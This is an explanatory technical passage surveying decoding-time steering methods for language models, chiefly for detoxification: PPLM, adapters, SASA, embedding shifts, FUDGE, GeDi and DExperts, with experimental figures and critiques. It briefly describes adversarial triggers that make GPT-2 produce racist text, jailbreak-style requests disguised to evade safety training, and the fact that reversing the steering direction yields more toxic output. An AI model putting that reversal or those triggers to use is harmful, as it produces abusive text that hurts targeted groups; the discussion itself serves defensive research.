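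The average for sentiment combines two very different results. Gradient steering alone raised the share of positive passages from 3.7 to 41.5 percent, but it raised the share of negative passages only from 34.8 to 37.8 percent. Steering seems to have helped most where the desired kind of text was rare to begin with.

In the sentiment test, steering without reranking also lowered the annotators' fluency rating by three quarters of a point, although perplexity barely changed, at 41.8 compared with 42.1 for plain GPT-2. An independent sentiment classifier, trained on different reviews, ranked the versions in nearly the same order as the annotators did, but with smaller gaps. Its scores were 52.2 percent for plain GPT-2, 64.4 percent with steering alone and 78.8 percent with steering and reranking.

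Small differences between these percentages mean little, because annotators' ratings of a passage depended partly on what they saw next to it. The full system scored 51.7 percent for topic relevance when compared with its own stripped-down versions and 47.8 percent when compared with a rival method. Reranking added five points to steering on topics, only slightly more than the difference between those two scores.

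Weighted decoding, the rival method, leaves the hidden states alone and changes the output probabilities directly. For sentiment, it multiplies each token's probability by the classifier's estimate for the text with that token added, which has the same form as the token-by-token Bayes rule. It got the sentiment right in 18.9 percent of passages, compared with 61.1 percent for PPLM. Dathathri and colleagues conclude that shifting hidden states works better than reweighting the output. But the comparison favored PPLM, which had a tuned step size, ten updates per token and a choice of ten drafts, while weighted decoding applied the classifier's estimate once, with no way to increase its weight. A better classifier or a larger weight might have closed much of the gap.

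### The detoxification test

For toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues used gradient steering without reranking, with ten moves of size 0.02 per token. Three of their prompts were single words that name a group of people ("Asians", "Jews" and "Blacks"). The other ten were adversarial triggers, nearly meaningless strings of words and word fragments that an attack algorithm had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text. GPT-2 wrote 50 passages per prompt with steering and 50 without, and four volunteers labelled each passage toxic or not.

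| Prompt | Toxic before | Toxic after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asians" | 5 of 50 (10%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 0.23 |
| "Jews" | 6 of 50 (12%) | 2 of 50 (4%) | 0.07 |
| "Blacks" | 4 of 50 (8%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 0.36 |
| Ten triggers together | 318 of 500 (63.6%) | 23 of 500 (4.6%) | about 10⁻⁸⁶ |

The share of toxic passages fell for every trigger, and the drop is far too large to be due to chance. Between 48 and 82 percent of passages were toxic before steering, depending on the trigger, compared with between 2 and 12 percent afterwards.

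The results for ordinary prompts don't establish whether PPLM helped. None of the three changes is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and one of them is a rise. (The p-value of 0.36 for "Blacks" is the chance of a rise that large, although it is labelled in the table as a test for a fall.) Together, the three prompts produced 15 toxic passages out of 150 before and 10 out of 150 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The samples were too small to detect anything but a large effect. For a prompt that started with 5 toxic passages in 50, only a fall to 1 or 0 would have been significant.

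The classifier may also have contributed less to the success with triggers than the results suggest. The attack algorithm had tuned each trigger to the unmodified GPT-2, and such strings tend to be fragile, so shifting the keys and values in an arbitrary direction might also have made them less effective. Testing random shifts of the same size would help settle this. So would testing triggers optimised against the steered model, which an attacker who knew about PPLM would use.

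Dathathri and colleagues also point out that almost the same mechanism could make a model more toxic, just by reversing the direction of the updates.

### Training a small module to imitate PPLM

Later researchers still applied a lightweight signal to a frozen model, but looked for ways to avoid PPLM's repeated backward passes. In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) wanted to steer DialoGPT, a chat model trained on 147 million Reddit conversations. PPLM was much too slow for live conversation, so they ran it in advance and trained on its output.

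They took 1,100 openings from 100 conversations and had PPLM write replies that were positive, negative, phrased as a question, or about business, sport or technology. They then trained a set of adapters for each of these six attributes on the replies to 80 percent of the openings and kept the rest for testing. Adapters are small modules, one on top of each transformer layer, that add a correction to the layer's output. Each set added less than 1.5 percent to the number of parameters, and DialoGPT's weights stayed fixed.

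The adapters imitated PPLM and outperformed it. An external classifier recognised the intended attribute in 70 percent of their replies and 50 percent of PPLM's, and their perplexity was lower, at 41.6 against 45.9. Human annotators also found that the adapters followed the attribute more closely, and saw no significant difference in how human the replies sounded. The adapters generated replies about 1,200 times as fast as PPLM.

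Part of this gain came from a narrower vocabulary. Dist-1 fell from 0.24 to 0.17, and Madotto and colleagues noticed that the negative adapter relied heavily on words such as "horrible", "terrible" and "worst". A sentiment classifier recognises such words easily, but they don't suit every conversation. The adapters are also much less flexible than PPLM, because each new attribute requires another round of generation and training, and they have no step size to adjust for each reply. None of the six attributes was toxicity, so the experiment doesn't show whether the approach works for safety.

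### Reading the hidden states without changing them

SASA, short for self-disciplined autoregressive sampling, keeps PPLM's most economical idea, a linear classifier on the base model's own hidden states, and drops the gradients. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, ran about two million labelled comments through the base model and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each. They then calculated the average state for non-toxic comments, $\mu_1$, the average for toxic ones, $\mu_2$, and the spread that the two groups share, $\Sigma$. If both groups follow bell curves with that spread, the best dividing line between them has a direct formula:

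$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\,\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{\mu_1 + \mu_2}{2}$$

The vector $w$ gives the direction from toxic to non-toxic, and $b$ is the midpoint. Nobody has to train anything by trial and error.

During generation, SASA appends each likely candidate token to the prefix and reads the resulting hidden state $h$. The margin, $w^{\top}(h - b)/\lVert w \rVert$, is the distance from $h$ to the dividing line, and it is negative on the toxic side. A softmax turns the candidates' margins into numbers that add up to 1. SASA multiplies these numbers by a steering strength $\beta$ and adds them to the logits. In one example, a hostile prompt breaks off at "I wish you". "Die" had the most negative margin of the candidates, and SASA cut its probability from 0.03 to 0.003.

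SASA therefore belongs with the methods that adjust the model's output, although it gets its signal from the hidden states. It only reads hidden states that real tokens have produced, so it can't push them into regions that no text produces. Ko and colleagues also prove that the rule optimally balances a high margin against closeness to the original probabilities. But the proof covers only one step at a time, so SASA is as greedy as PPLM.

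Ko and colleagues tested it on the RealToxicityPrompts prompts that most reliably lead to toxic text. With Meta's Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning, the strongest setting lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.87 to 0.43 and raised perplexity from 5.3 to 7.2. With the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, toxicity fell further, from 0.73 to 0.23. They suggest that safety training makes toxicity easier to detect in a model's hidden states. An instruction-tuned model may also have more polite alternatives among its likely next tokens, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

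Adding a blocklist of 403 words to SASA lowered Llama 2's figure again, from 0.43 to 0.18. The linear classifier had evidently missed a lot of ordinary swearing. But the blocklist also raised perplexity to 19.7, so the two methods together damaged the text much more than SASA alone.

### Moving the prompt's embeddings

The most recent descendants go back to moving vectors inside the model, but only at its entrance. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, shift the embeddings of the prompt and leave everything after them alone. They also do without a backward pass. If $X$ is the matrix of prompt embeddings and $\Phi(X)$ the toxicity score of the model's completed response, they estimate the gradient from $N$ random trials:

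$$g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\, U_i$$

Each $U_i$ is a matrix of random noise and $\mu$ is a small number. The software adds the noise to the embeddings, has the model respond, and records how much the score changed. Each noise matrix gets a positive weight if it made the response more toxic and a negative weight if it made it less toxic, so moving $X$ in the opposite direction to the weighted average should lower the score. A limit on the angle between the new and original embeddings serves the same purpose as PPLM's KL term and keeps the prompt close to what the user wrote.

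With this design, the scorer can be any service that returns a number, because the software doesn't need access to its internals. It scores whole responses, which avoids the greedy one-token horizon of PPLM and SASA, but the model has to write many responses to deliver one.

The first version worked on raw pretrained models and short continuations. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), Saglam and Kalogerias applied the method to five instruction-tuned models, using OpenAI's moderation service to rate text in 13 categories of harm. The software lowers whichever rating is highest until it drops below 0.1 or ten rounds have passed. On 2,000 harmful requests disguised to get around safety training, the number of prompts with flagged responses fell from 218 to 0 for Llama 3.1, from 165 to 0 for Alibaba's Qwen3, and to 0 for two other models. For the smallest model, Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion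 parameters, it fell from 278 to 59. The embeddings changed so little that the nearest token to each one was still the original.

These zeros are less impressive than they look, because the method stops when a response scores below 0.1 on the same service used to measure its success, and such a response is very unlikely to be flagged. The method also generates and scores several responses in every round, so some of its success may come from repeated checking rather than from the gradient. The three rival defences don't use the moderation score to choose a response, so comparing the method with them can't separate the two effects. A fairer comparison would add random noise to the embeddings the same number of times and return the response with the lowest score.

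Gemma's results also suggest that the method depends on existing safety training. Saglam and Kalogerias say it amplifies this training but does not fully replace it. The method failed when they reversed the direction to make responses more harmful. They attribute this to the same safety training, because small changes to the prompt mostly lead from one refusal to another. PPLM was designed for raw models, which have not been trained to refuse.

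## How does FUDGE use a prediction of how the text will end?

FUDGE, short for Future Discriminators for Generation, trains a classifier to predict whether the finished text will have the desired attribute, and uses that prediction to choose the next token. PPLM's classifier, by contrast, evaluates only one token beyond what the model has written. FUDGE needs the base model's output probabilities, but not its weights, gradients or hidden states.

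### From Bayes' rule to the next word

The chance that the next token is $x_i$ and that the finished text has attribute $a$ can be split in two ways:

$$p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, a)\; p(a \mid x_{1:i-1}) = p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\; p(a \mid x_{1:i})$$

Dividing both sides by $p(a \mid x_{1:i-1})$ gives the token-by-token Bayes rule that FUDGE applies, with its denominator written out:

$$p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, a) = \frac{p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\; p(a \mid x_{1:i})}{p(a \mid x_{1:i-1})}$$

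In the neighbour example, the new probabilities are 0.530 for "friendly", 0.386 for "quiet", 0.081 for "total" and 0.003 for the insult. FUDGE has cut the probability of "total" to less than half its original 0.20 before any insult appears.

Steering this one word would make 91.1 percent of the sentences non-toxic. Making the other 8.9 percent non-toxic depends on steering the words that follow. After "total", a perfect predictor gives every insult a score of zero, which leaves only "stranger".

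With a perfect predictor, applying the rule at every step samples exactly from $p(x \mid a)$. To see why, multiply the steps together:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\,\frac{p(a \mid x_{1:i})}{p(a \mid x_{1:i-1})} = p(x)\,\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(a)} = p(x \mid a)$$

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, so only the last numerator and the first denominator remain. Because the divisors under a ban don't cancel like this, the ban made "total stranger" far too common, an error that FUDGE with a perfect predictor would avoid.

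The cancellation works only because the classifier predicts how the text will end. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) proves that reweighting each token by its immediate reward is exact only at the last token. Every earlier step needs a correction for later rewards.

### Training on unfinished texts

Yang and Klein train the classifier on every prefix of each labelled text, and give each prefix the label of the full text. A toxic comment of 20 tokens becomes 20 training examples, all labelled "toxic", including the one that consists only of "The". Many harmless comments also begin with "The", so the best the classifier can do is learn what share of comments with that beginning end up non-toxic. That share is $p(a \mid x_{1:i})$.

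The share depends on who wrote the texts. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) points out that FUDGE's training objective leads to the right distribution only if the continuations come from the base model. A classifier trained on internet comments learns how commenters finish "The new neighbour is a total", and GPT-2 may finish it differently. Yang and Klein avoided this problem in two of their three experiments by training on 10 million texts that GPT-2 generated. Doing the same for toxicity would require a judge to label the generated texts, and the predictor would also learn the judge's mistakes.

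The classifier also has to be small, because the software runs it once for each candidate token. Yang and Klein use an LSTM, a type of network that reads a text token by token and keeps a running summary. They score only the 200 tokens that the base model ranks as most likely. In their topic experiment, the main measure of success rose from 0.54 with 100 candidates to 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400, so a longer list would have helped little.

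The cut still weakens the guarantee. FUDGE can't generate any text that needs a token outside the top 200. The scores of the remaining tokens also no longer add up to $p(a \mid x_{1:i-1})$, so the terms in the product don't fully cancel, and FUDGE distorts the probabilities somewhat, as a ban does. The effect is small if the missing tokens were improbable anyway, but it could be large if the attribute depends on one rare word, such as a particular rhyme.

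### What prediction errors do

A real classifier is never perfect, and small errors can add up. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, illustrate this with a model that writes the letters a, b and c at random, each with probability one third. The goal is a 50-letter text without any c. Rejection sampling would need about 640 million drafts to find one, whereas FUDGE with a perfect predictor writes one at the first attempt, choosing a and b equally often.

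Suppose the predictor overrates every text that ends in the letter a by 10 percent. The letter a then comes up 52.4 percent of the time. A text of 10,000 letters would contain about 5,240 instead of 5,000, a gap of nearly five standard deviations, so almost none of these texts would look like typical draws from the right distribution. In 20 letters, the length of a RealToxicityPrompts continuation, the difference would be too small to notice. The text never contains a c in either case. This particular error preserves the attribute but makes the text less like the base model's, a change that a toxicity score would not detect.

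Other errors do let the unwanted text through. In a second example, the predictor is right but one token late. Its score then depends only on the prefix, so every candidate gets the same score, the scores cancel in the rescaling, and the model writes as it would without FUDGE. A toxicity classifier that reacts to an insult only after the insult is in the text has a similar fault. FUDGE therefore needs a predictor that can tell apart candidates that follow the same prefix, which high accuracy across many different texts does not guarantee.

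Errors don't compound if the predictions are consistent, meaning that they would be exactly right for some slightly different attribute, but FUDGE's training doesn't ensure this. Rohatgi and colleagues address the problem by letting the software delete tokens as well as add them. At each step, it either adds a token, using FUDGE's usual weights, or removes the last one, with a weight equal to the current text's score. It therefore tends to delete when the possible continuations look worse than that score implied. They prove that this method reaches the right distribution if the predictor's errors stay within a fixed factor and the software can evaluate finished texts exactly. The number of steps grows at least as fast as the square of the text's length.

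### Rhyme, topic and formality

Yang and Klein first tested FUDGE on poetry. They gave GPT-2 Medium the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, and the model had to write a second line that rhymed, kept to iambic pentameter and ended a sentence. A rule-based program checked the results. Their second experiment reused PPLM's topic test, but they scored it by counting related words that were not on the topic word lists, because a model could otherwise score well by repeating the listed words.

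| Method | Correct couplets | Perplexity, couplets | Related words per passage | Perplexity, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 0 | 44.3 | 0.22 | 37.1 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.21 | 55.8 | 0.28 | 24.9 |
| PPLM | 0 | 60.8 | 0.48 | 43.1 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 70.9 | 0.59 | 40.7 |

FUDGE's success rate on couplets is remarkable because its training texts contained almost no correct couplets. In one example, a line had to rhyme with "fear" and end on the tenth syllable. After seven syllables, FUDGE could have written "clear" immediately, but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. Shakespeare's lines scored 0.45, mostly because the checker uses a modern pronunciation dictionary and rejects loose rhymes.

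PPLM's score of zero on the poetry task is weaker evidence against using gradients than it seems, because its metre and rhyme classifiers were very poor. Those classifiers took GPT-2's last hidden layer as input, and Yang and Klein suspect that this layer doesn't hold the relevant information in an accessible form. FUDGE's classifiers take the text itself as input. The comparison on topics is fairer, though PPLM ran without its reranking step. Annotators judged 74 percent of FUDGE's passages to be on topic, compared with 45 percent of PPLM's, and rated their fluency about equally, at 4.16 and 4.05 out of 5.

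This result also undermines Dathathri and colleagues' conclusion that shifting hidden states works better than reweighting the output, since FUDGE reweights the output. Simple weighted decoding, which adds a fixed bonus to the listed words, did as badly for Yang and Klein as it had in the PPLM experiments. It often just repeated the list, and its fluency rating was 2.50. The important difference seems to be whether the classifier predicts how the text will end.

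In the third experiment, FUDGE steered a translation model toward more formal English as it translated informal Spanish phone conversations. The average formality score rose from 0.41 to 0.48 with a model adapted to such conversations, and from 0.45 to 0.51 with one that wasn't. The translations stayed as close to the reference versions as before, or came slightly closer. Many of FUDGE's changes only corrected capitals and punctuation. Rewriting the finished translations with a separate style model raised formality to 0.97 but lost much of the meaning, and the BLEU score (out of 100) fell from 22.0 to 9.6.

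Yang and Klein did not test FUDGE on toxicity. Of their three tasks, formality is the closest to it, because it is also a matter of style and its classifier was also trained on human writing rather than the base model's output. FUDGE changed the text least on that task, so its strong result on couplets is a poor guide to how well it would detoxify text.

Other researchers have since adapted FUDGE. *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2025) reports training the LSTM on Jigsaw's labelled comments and using it to steer GPT-2. *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (2025) describes C-FUDGE, which sets a token's probability to zero if the classifier predicts an unsafe ending. In the neighbour example, with a cutoff at 0.5, C-FUDGE would ban "total" along with the insult. That makes toxic sentences rarer than one round of ordinary FUDGE does, but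 it also prevents the model from writing the harmless phrase "a total stranger".

### Combining attributes

FUDGE can steer towards several attributes at once without a new classifier for the combination. If the attributes are independent of each other given the prefix, then

$$\log p(a_1, a_2 \mid x_{1:i}) = \log p(a_1 \mid x_{1:i}) + \log p(a_2 \mid x_{1:i})$$

and the software adds both terms to the base model's log-probabilities. Yang and Klein built the couplet system this way, from separate predictors for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence. For topics, the predictor estimated whether a given word would appear later in the text. A passage about space doesn't need every word on the space list, so they aimed for about four. With $N$ words on the list, they multiplied the sum of the $N$ log-probabilities by $4/N$. Aiming for eight words raised the success score from 0.59 to 0.76 and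 perplexity from 40.7 to 56.5.

The assumption that attributes are independent is often doubtful. Suppose that half of the possible continuations of a prefix are political and 90 percent are non-toxic. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.45 as the share that are both. If all the toxic continuations are political, the true share is 0.40, and FUDGE will overrate tokens that lead towards politics.

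In TRACE, Weng and colleagues need only a weaker assumption because of how they define an attribute. Their classifier gives each token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights of all the tokens in a text. Multiplying two classifiers' weights token by token combines them into one, which only requires the attributes to be independent given the finished text. On 7,500 prompts, steering GPT-2 Large towards text that was both non-toxic and political lowered toxicity probability by 89 percent, compared with 90 percent for detoxification alone, and doubled the average political score from 0.17 to 0.34. The two attributes didn't noticeably conflict in these prompts, so attributes that do conflict may not combine as well.

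The simple classifier also makes the prediction much easier. Weng and colleagues fit a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of language model, to 10 million texts from the base model. Under this model, TRACE can sum over all continuations exactly by working backwards from the last token. Training for a new attribute then takes about ten seconds. TRACE accounts for future text better than FUDGE does, but it measures toxicity more crudely, because its classifier ignores context and fits toxicity scores far less closely than a neural network does.

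### GeDi

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, get the same kind of probability from a language model instead of a classifier. They fine-tune a small model on labelled texts, each with a control code in front that gives its class. The result is a class-conditional language model: given the code for "toxic", it predicts the next token of a toxic comment, and given the code for "non-toxic", that of a harmless one. If $c$ is the wanted class and $\bar c$ the unwanted one, Bayes' rule turns these predictions into a classification:

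$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c) \prod_{j=1}^{t} P(x_j \mid x_{1:j-1}, c)}{\sum_{c' \in \{c,\, \bar c\}} P(c') \prod_{j=1}^{t} P(x_j \mid x_{1:j-1}, c')}$$

Suppose both classes are equally common and "The new neighbour is a" is equally likely in both. If "total" has a probability of 0.06 with the non-toxic code and 0.14 with the toxic one, the chance that the text is non-toxic is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.14) = 0.30, the same figure FUDGE used. The software then multiplies the base model's probability for the token by this chance raised to a power $\omega$ greater than 1, which steers the text more strongly than Bayes' rule would. It also discards the candidate tokens with the lowest chances of non-toxic text.

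Words that are common in both classes cancel out, which lets GeDi use training data from a narrow source. Krause and colleagues trained a model on film reviews and used it to continue passages from books. Annotators thought 55 to 65 percent of the continuations resembled film reviews when the model wrote them itself, compared with 2 to 16 percent when it only steered GPT-2 XL.

Krause and colleagues also raise each product of probabilities to the power $\alpha/t$, where $\alpha$ is a number learned in training and $t$ is the length of the text so far. They found that this made generation more robust at different lengths. It also makes a single insult count for less the later it comes, so GeDi's steering weakens as the text grows.

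FUDGE and GeDi both need finished texts with labels, and both need to split text into the same tokens as the base model. FUDGE probably has the easier learning task. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) gives the example of a trivial attribute, whether a text begins with "The". A classifier like FUDGE's has almost nothing to learn, while a class-conditional model like GeDi's has to learn how all such texts continue. This is an intuition rather than an experimental result, but Krause and colleagues found that ordinary language-model training produced weaker classifiers, so they added a second training objective that rewards correct classification.

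GeDi can score the whole vocabulary at once. A language model produces a probability for every token in a single pass, so GeDi needs only two passes, one per control code. A classifier needs one pass per candidate, or about 50,000 for GPT-2's full vocabulary. Krause and colleagues estimate that GeDi needs about 10,000 times less computation, but they assume that the classifier is similar in size to GeDi's model and scores every token. FUDGE's LSTM has only one or two million parameters and scores 200 candidates. By a rough count, that takes fewer multiplications than two passes through GeDi's 345-million-parameter model.

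### Prefix classifiers on newer models

Research supports FUDGE's premise that predicting how a text will end differs from recognising what it already contains. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) stopped reasoning models after each sentence, had them finish the answer ten times and recorded how often a given behaviour followed, such as complying with a harmful request. This labels every prefix with an estimated probability, whereas FUDGE gives each one a single yes or no. A classifier of present content would not distinguish the openings "Okay, so I need to" and "Alright, so I need to", but in one case a model went on to comply 70 percent of the time after the first and 40 percent after the second.

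Kortukov and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the models' hidden states to predict the more likely behaviour, with 64 to 91 percent accuracy. Classifiers trained only on final answers were clearly worse, especially early in the reasoning. To steer the model, the researchers generate several versions of the next sentence and keep the one with the best predicted ending, which barely affects the quality of the text.

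Much of the evidence that a chat model's answer is harmful appears early. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), safety classifiers trained only on complete responses performed 85 to 95 percent as well on the first 30 percent of a response as on the full text. *ForeSight* (2026) describes a predictor that uses only the model's hidden states after the first token. Such predictors could be used to stop a bad answer early, but it is less clear whether they could help choose between two candidate words, since much of their accuracy may come from recognising a dangerous request. Like FUDGE, Controlled Decoding and the method in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) steer with estimates of how a text will end.

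FUDGE also works on models much larger than GPT-2. Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, used it to keep a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's Japanese simple enough for beginners. They trained a small classifier to predict a sentence's difficulty from its opening, and used it to score the model's 50 most likely next tokens. Students understood 83.3 percent of the replies, compared with 39.4 percent when the model was only instructed to write simply. The study had only six participants, but the gap is wide. Jin and colleagues gave the classifier's logits a weight of 0.8 and the base model's a weight of 0.2, which by itself would flatten the model's preferences as much as a temperature of 5. They suspect that the top-50 limit kept the text fluent.

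A ready-made classifier can also steer a model, without the special training that FUDGE requires. *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding* (Coroi, 2026) steered an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier. Detoxify rates each of the top 20 candidates for six kinds of toxicity, including insults, threats and profanity, and the software weights the six ratings by how much a particular user dislikes each kind. This brought the responses 15 to 21 percent closer to the toxicity levels that users had accepted in the past, with almost no effect on perplexity. However, Detoxify rates the text so far and doesn't predict how it will end, so it would probably give "total" a low toxicity rating, and give a high one only when the insult was the next candidate.

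## How does DExperts combine an expert and an anti-expert?

DExperts, short for Decoding-time Experts, uses two copies of GPT-2 instead of a classifier. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the expert on harmless comments and the anti-expert on toxic ones.

### The rule

If $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, the software draws the next token from

$$\tilde{p} = \text{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\big)$$

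Since only the differences between logits matter, the same rule can take the form of a product:

$$\tilde{p}(v) \propto p(v) \left(\frac{p^+(v)}{p^-(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

A token therefore needs a fairly high probability from the base model and the expert, and a low one from the anti-expert. For the neighbour example, suppose the expert and anti-expert give the probabilities below and α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues use for toxicity.

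| Next word | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Ratio | Base × ratio² | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.25 | 2.025 | 0.676 |
| quiet | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.75 | 0.919 | 0.307 |
| total | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.017 |
| the insult | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

Steering this one word would make 95.9 percent of the sentences non-toxic, compared with 91.1 percent under Bayes' rule. But it would also suppress some harmless text. Because the probability of "total" falls to 0.017, "total stranger" can appear in at most 1.7 percent of sentences, whereas exact conditioning would put it in 8.1 percent.

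Reversing the sign of α steers the base model towards the anti-expert, so the same arithmetic can also produce harmful text.

### Truncating the base model's vocabulary first

The ratio is least reliable for very rare tokens. Suppose the base model gives a stray symbol a probability of one in a million after "The new neighbour is a", while the expert gives it three in a million and the anti-expert one in a billion. The ratio is then 3,000, and its square, nine million, would make the symbol the next token 75 percent of the time. This boost has nothing to do with toxicity. Both models were trained on too few examples of the symbol in such contexts to estimate its probability well, and the rule magnifies the difference between their poor estimates.

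Liu and colleagues therefore truncate the base model's distribution before combining it with the experts. The software finds the base model's nucleus with p = 0.9, sets all other logits to minus infinity, and then adds the difference between the expert's and anti-expert's logits. It samples from the result without truncating again. The two extra models can reorder the tokens that are plausible under the base model, but they can't restore any from the tail.

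The truncation also limits how safe the method can be. If the base model gives an insult a probability of 0.95, the nucleus contains only that insult, and DExperts always writes it, whatever the other two models predict. A blocklist containing the word would have stopped it. This is probably uncommon after ordinary prompts and more common after hostile ones, where the base model may have no polite word in its nucleus.

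### Why the expert has to share the anti-expert's domain

Fine-tuning on toxic comments teaches a model both abusive language and the general style of comments. Suppose "you" is three times as common in comments, toxic or not, as in GPT-2's usual web text. If the expert has also been trained on comments, the ratio of the expert's probability for "you" to the anti-expert's stays near 1, as it does for such words in GeDi. If the base model served as the expert, the ratio would be one third. With α = 2, this would reduce the weight of "you" to a ninth of its original value, with no safety benefit.

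Liu and colleagues say that no language model is free of social bias, and that the expert is there to model the same domain and sharpen the contrast. They tested this by removing it. Putting the base model in the expert's place turns the rule into

$$\tilde{p} = \text{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)\,z - \alpha\, z^-\big)$$

With GPT-2 Large used for every model, this version had a toxicity probability of 0.191, compared with 0.128 for the full method. Text quality worsened more, with perplexity rising from 32.4 to 52.0 and Dist-3 falling from 0.84 to 0.73.

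The expert mattered even more for sentiment. Liu and colleagues took prompts for which all 25 of GPT-2's continuations were negative, and tried to steer the model towards positive text. Subtracting a negative model alone made only 4.4 percent of continuations positive. With a positive expert as well, the figure was 36.4 percent, though part of that gain may come from a higher steering strength (3.2 instead of 2). The negative model alone apparently gives GPT-2 little guidance towards positive text.

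### What the ratio measures

If the expert gives the probability of a token in non-toxic comments and the anti-expert its probability in toxic ones, Bayes' rule connects their ratio to the chance that the comment is non-toxic. Write $\bar a$ for the absence of the attribute. Then

$$\frac{p(a \mid x_{1:i})}{p(\bar a \mid x_{1:i})} = \frac{p(a \mid x_{1:i-1})}{p(\bar a \mid x_{1:i-1})} \times \frac{p^+(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})}{p^-(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})}$$

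The left side is the odds that the text is non-toxic after the new token, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The ratio therefore measures how much the token shifts the odds. In the table, "friendly" multiplies the odds by 2.25 and "total" halves them.

The labels apply to whole comments, so the ratio partly reflects how the text is likely to continue, as Yang and Klein's classifier does. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the opening "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Their toxic model gives "her" more weight than "his" because, although neither word is offensive, "her" starts a description of an assault much more often.

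DExperts differs from FUDGE in how it uses its estimates. FUDGE multiplies by a probability, which is exact if the predictor is perfect, while DExperts multiplies by a change in odds, which is not guaranteed to be exact even if both its models are perfect. For example, with α set to 1 and a perfect expert and anti-expert, trained on the base model's own non-toxic and toxic sentences about the neighbour, the rule gives "friendly" 0.772, "quiet" 0.225 and "total" 0.003. The correct probabilities are 0.530, 0.386 and 0.081. The rule overshoots because the perfect expert's probabilities are already correct, but it then multiplies them by the base model's and divides by the anti-expert's.

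In practice, the expert has learned from online comments, so on its own it would generate text that reads like them. Using the ratio of expert to anti-expert probabilities removes most of that style, and the base model supplies its own. But this makes the method inexact, so α can't be derived from theory.

GeDi, by Krause and colleagues, turns the same kind of ratio into a probability for the whole text so far, whereas DExperts uses only the ratio for the current token. This matters when the prefix already looks safe. Suppose the odds of a non-toxic text are 100 to 1 before the next word. After "friendly" they are 225 to 1 (a probability of 0.996), and after "total" they are 50 to 1 (0.980). GeDi raises these probabilities to a power, but even at the recommended setting of 30 it favours "friendly" by a factor of only 1.6, ignoring its adjustment for length. DExperts with α = 2 favours "friendly"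 by a factor of 20, as it would after a hostile prefix.

This makes DExperts the blunter method. When a text is very unlikely to become toxic, GeDi's use of Bayes' rule barely changes the word probabilities, but DExperts still lowers the probability of every word that is slightly more common in toxic comments. But GeDi depends on its running estimate of whether the whole text is safe. If it wrongly rates a text as almost certainly safe, it hardly steers, a weakness DExperts doesn't have.

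### Training data and access to the base model

The comments came from a public Jigsaw competition on unintended bias in toxicity classification, in which several people had rated each comment. Liu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did and as non-toxic only if none did, and left out the rest. This gave them 159,782 toxic comments and 1,401,762 non-toxic ones, or about 10 million and 92 million tokens. They fine-tuned GPT-2 in three sizes, from 124 to 774 million parameters, for one pass through the comments. The smallest anti-expert took 18 minutes to train on one graphics card, and the largest expert took 14 and a half hours.

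DExperts can reduce toxicity with much less training data. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained pairs of models on between 40,960 and 10.24 million tokens each and tested them on 1,000 prompts. The smallest set is about 650 comments, less than 0.4 percent of the toxic data, and takes about three minutes to train on. It still lowered GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity from 0.527 to roughly the level that GeDi reached, 0.363, and more data lowered it further. So little data is probably enough because GPT-2's original training text already contained plenty of abuse, so fine-tuning only has to make the model produce it more often, and α then doubles the effect.

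A single forum or small organisation could collect a few hundred examples of what its own members object to and train an anti-expert on them. Liu and colleagues suggest this use but tested only the general notion of toxicity in the Jigsaw comments.

The expert and anti-expert also don't have to be related to the base model, as long as they split text into the same tokens. Liu and colleagues used their GPT-2 expert and anti-expert to steer Ada, a version of GPT-3 that they could reach only through OpenAI's interface. The interface returned log-probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, so DExperts reweighted those and sampled from them. On the usual non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111 and the expected maximum toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293, about as large an improvement as on GPT-2. Losing the rest of the vocabulary did little harm because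 DExperts discards unlikely tokens anyway.

### How far the steering strength can go

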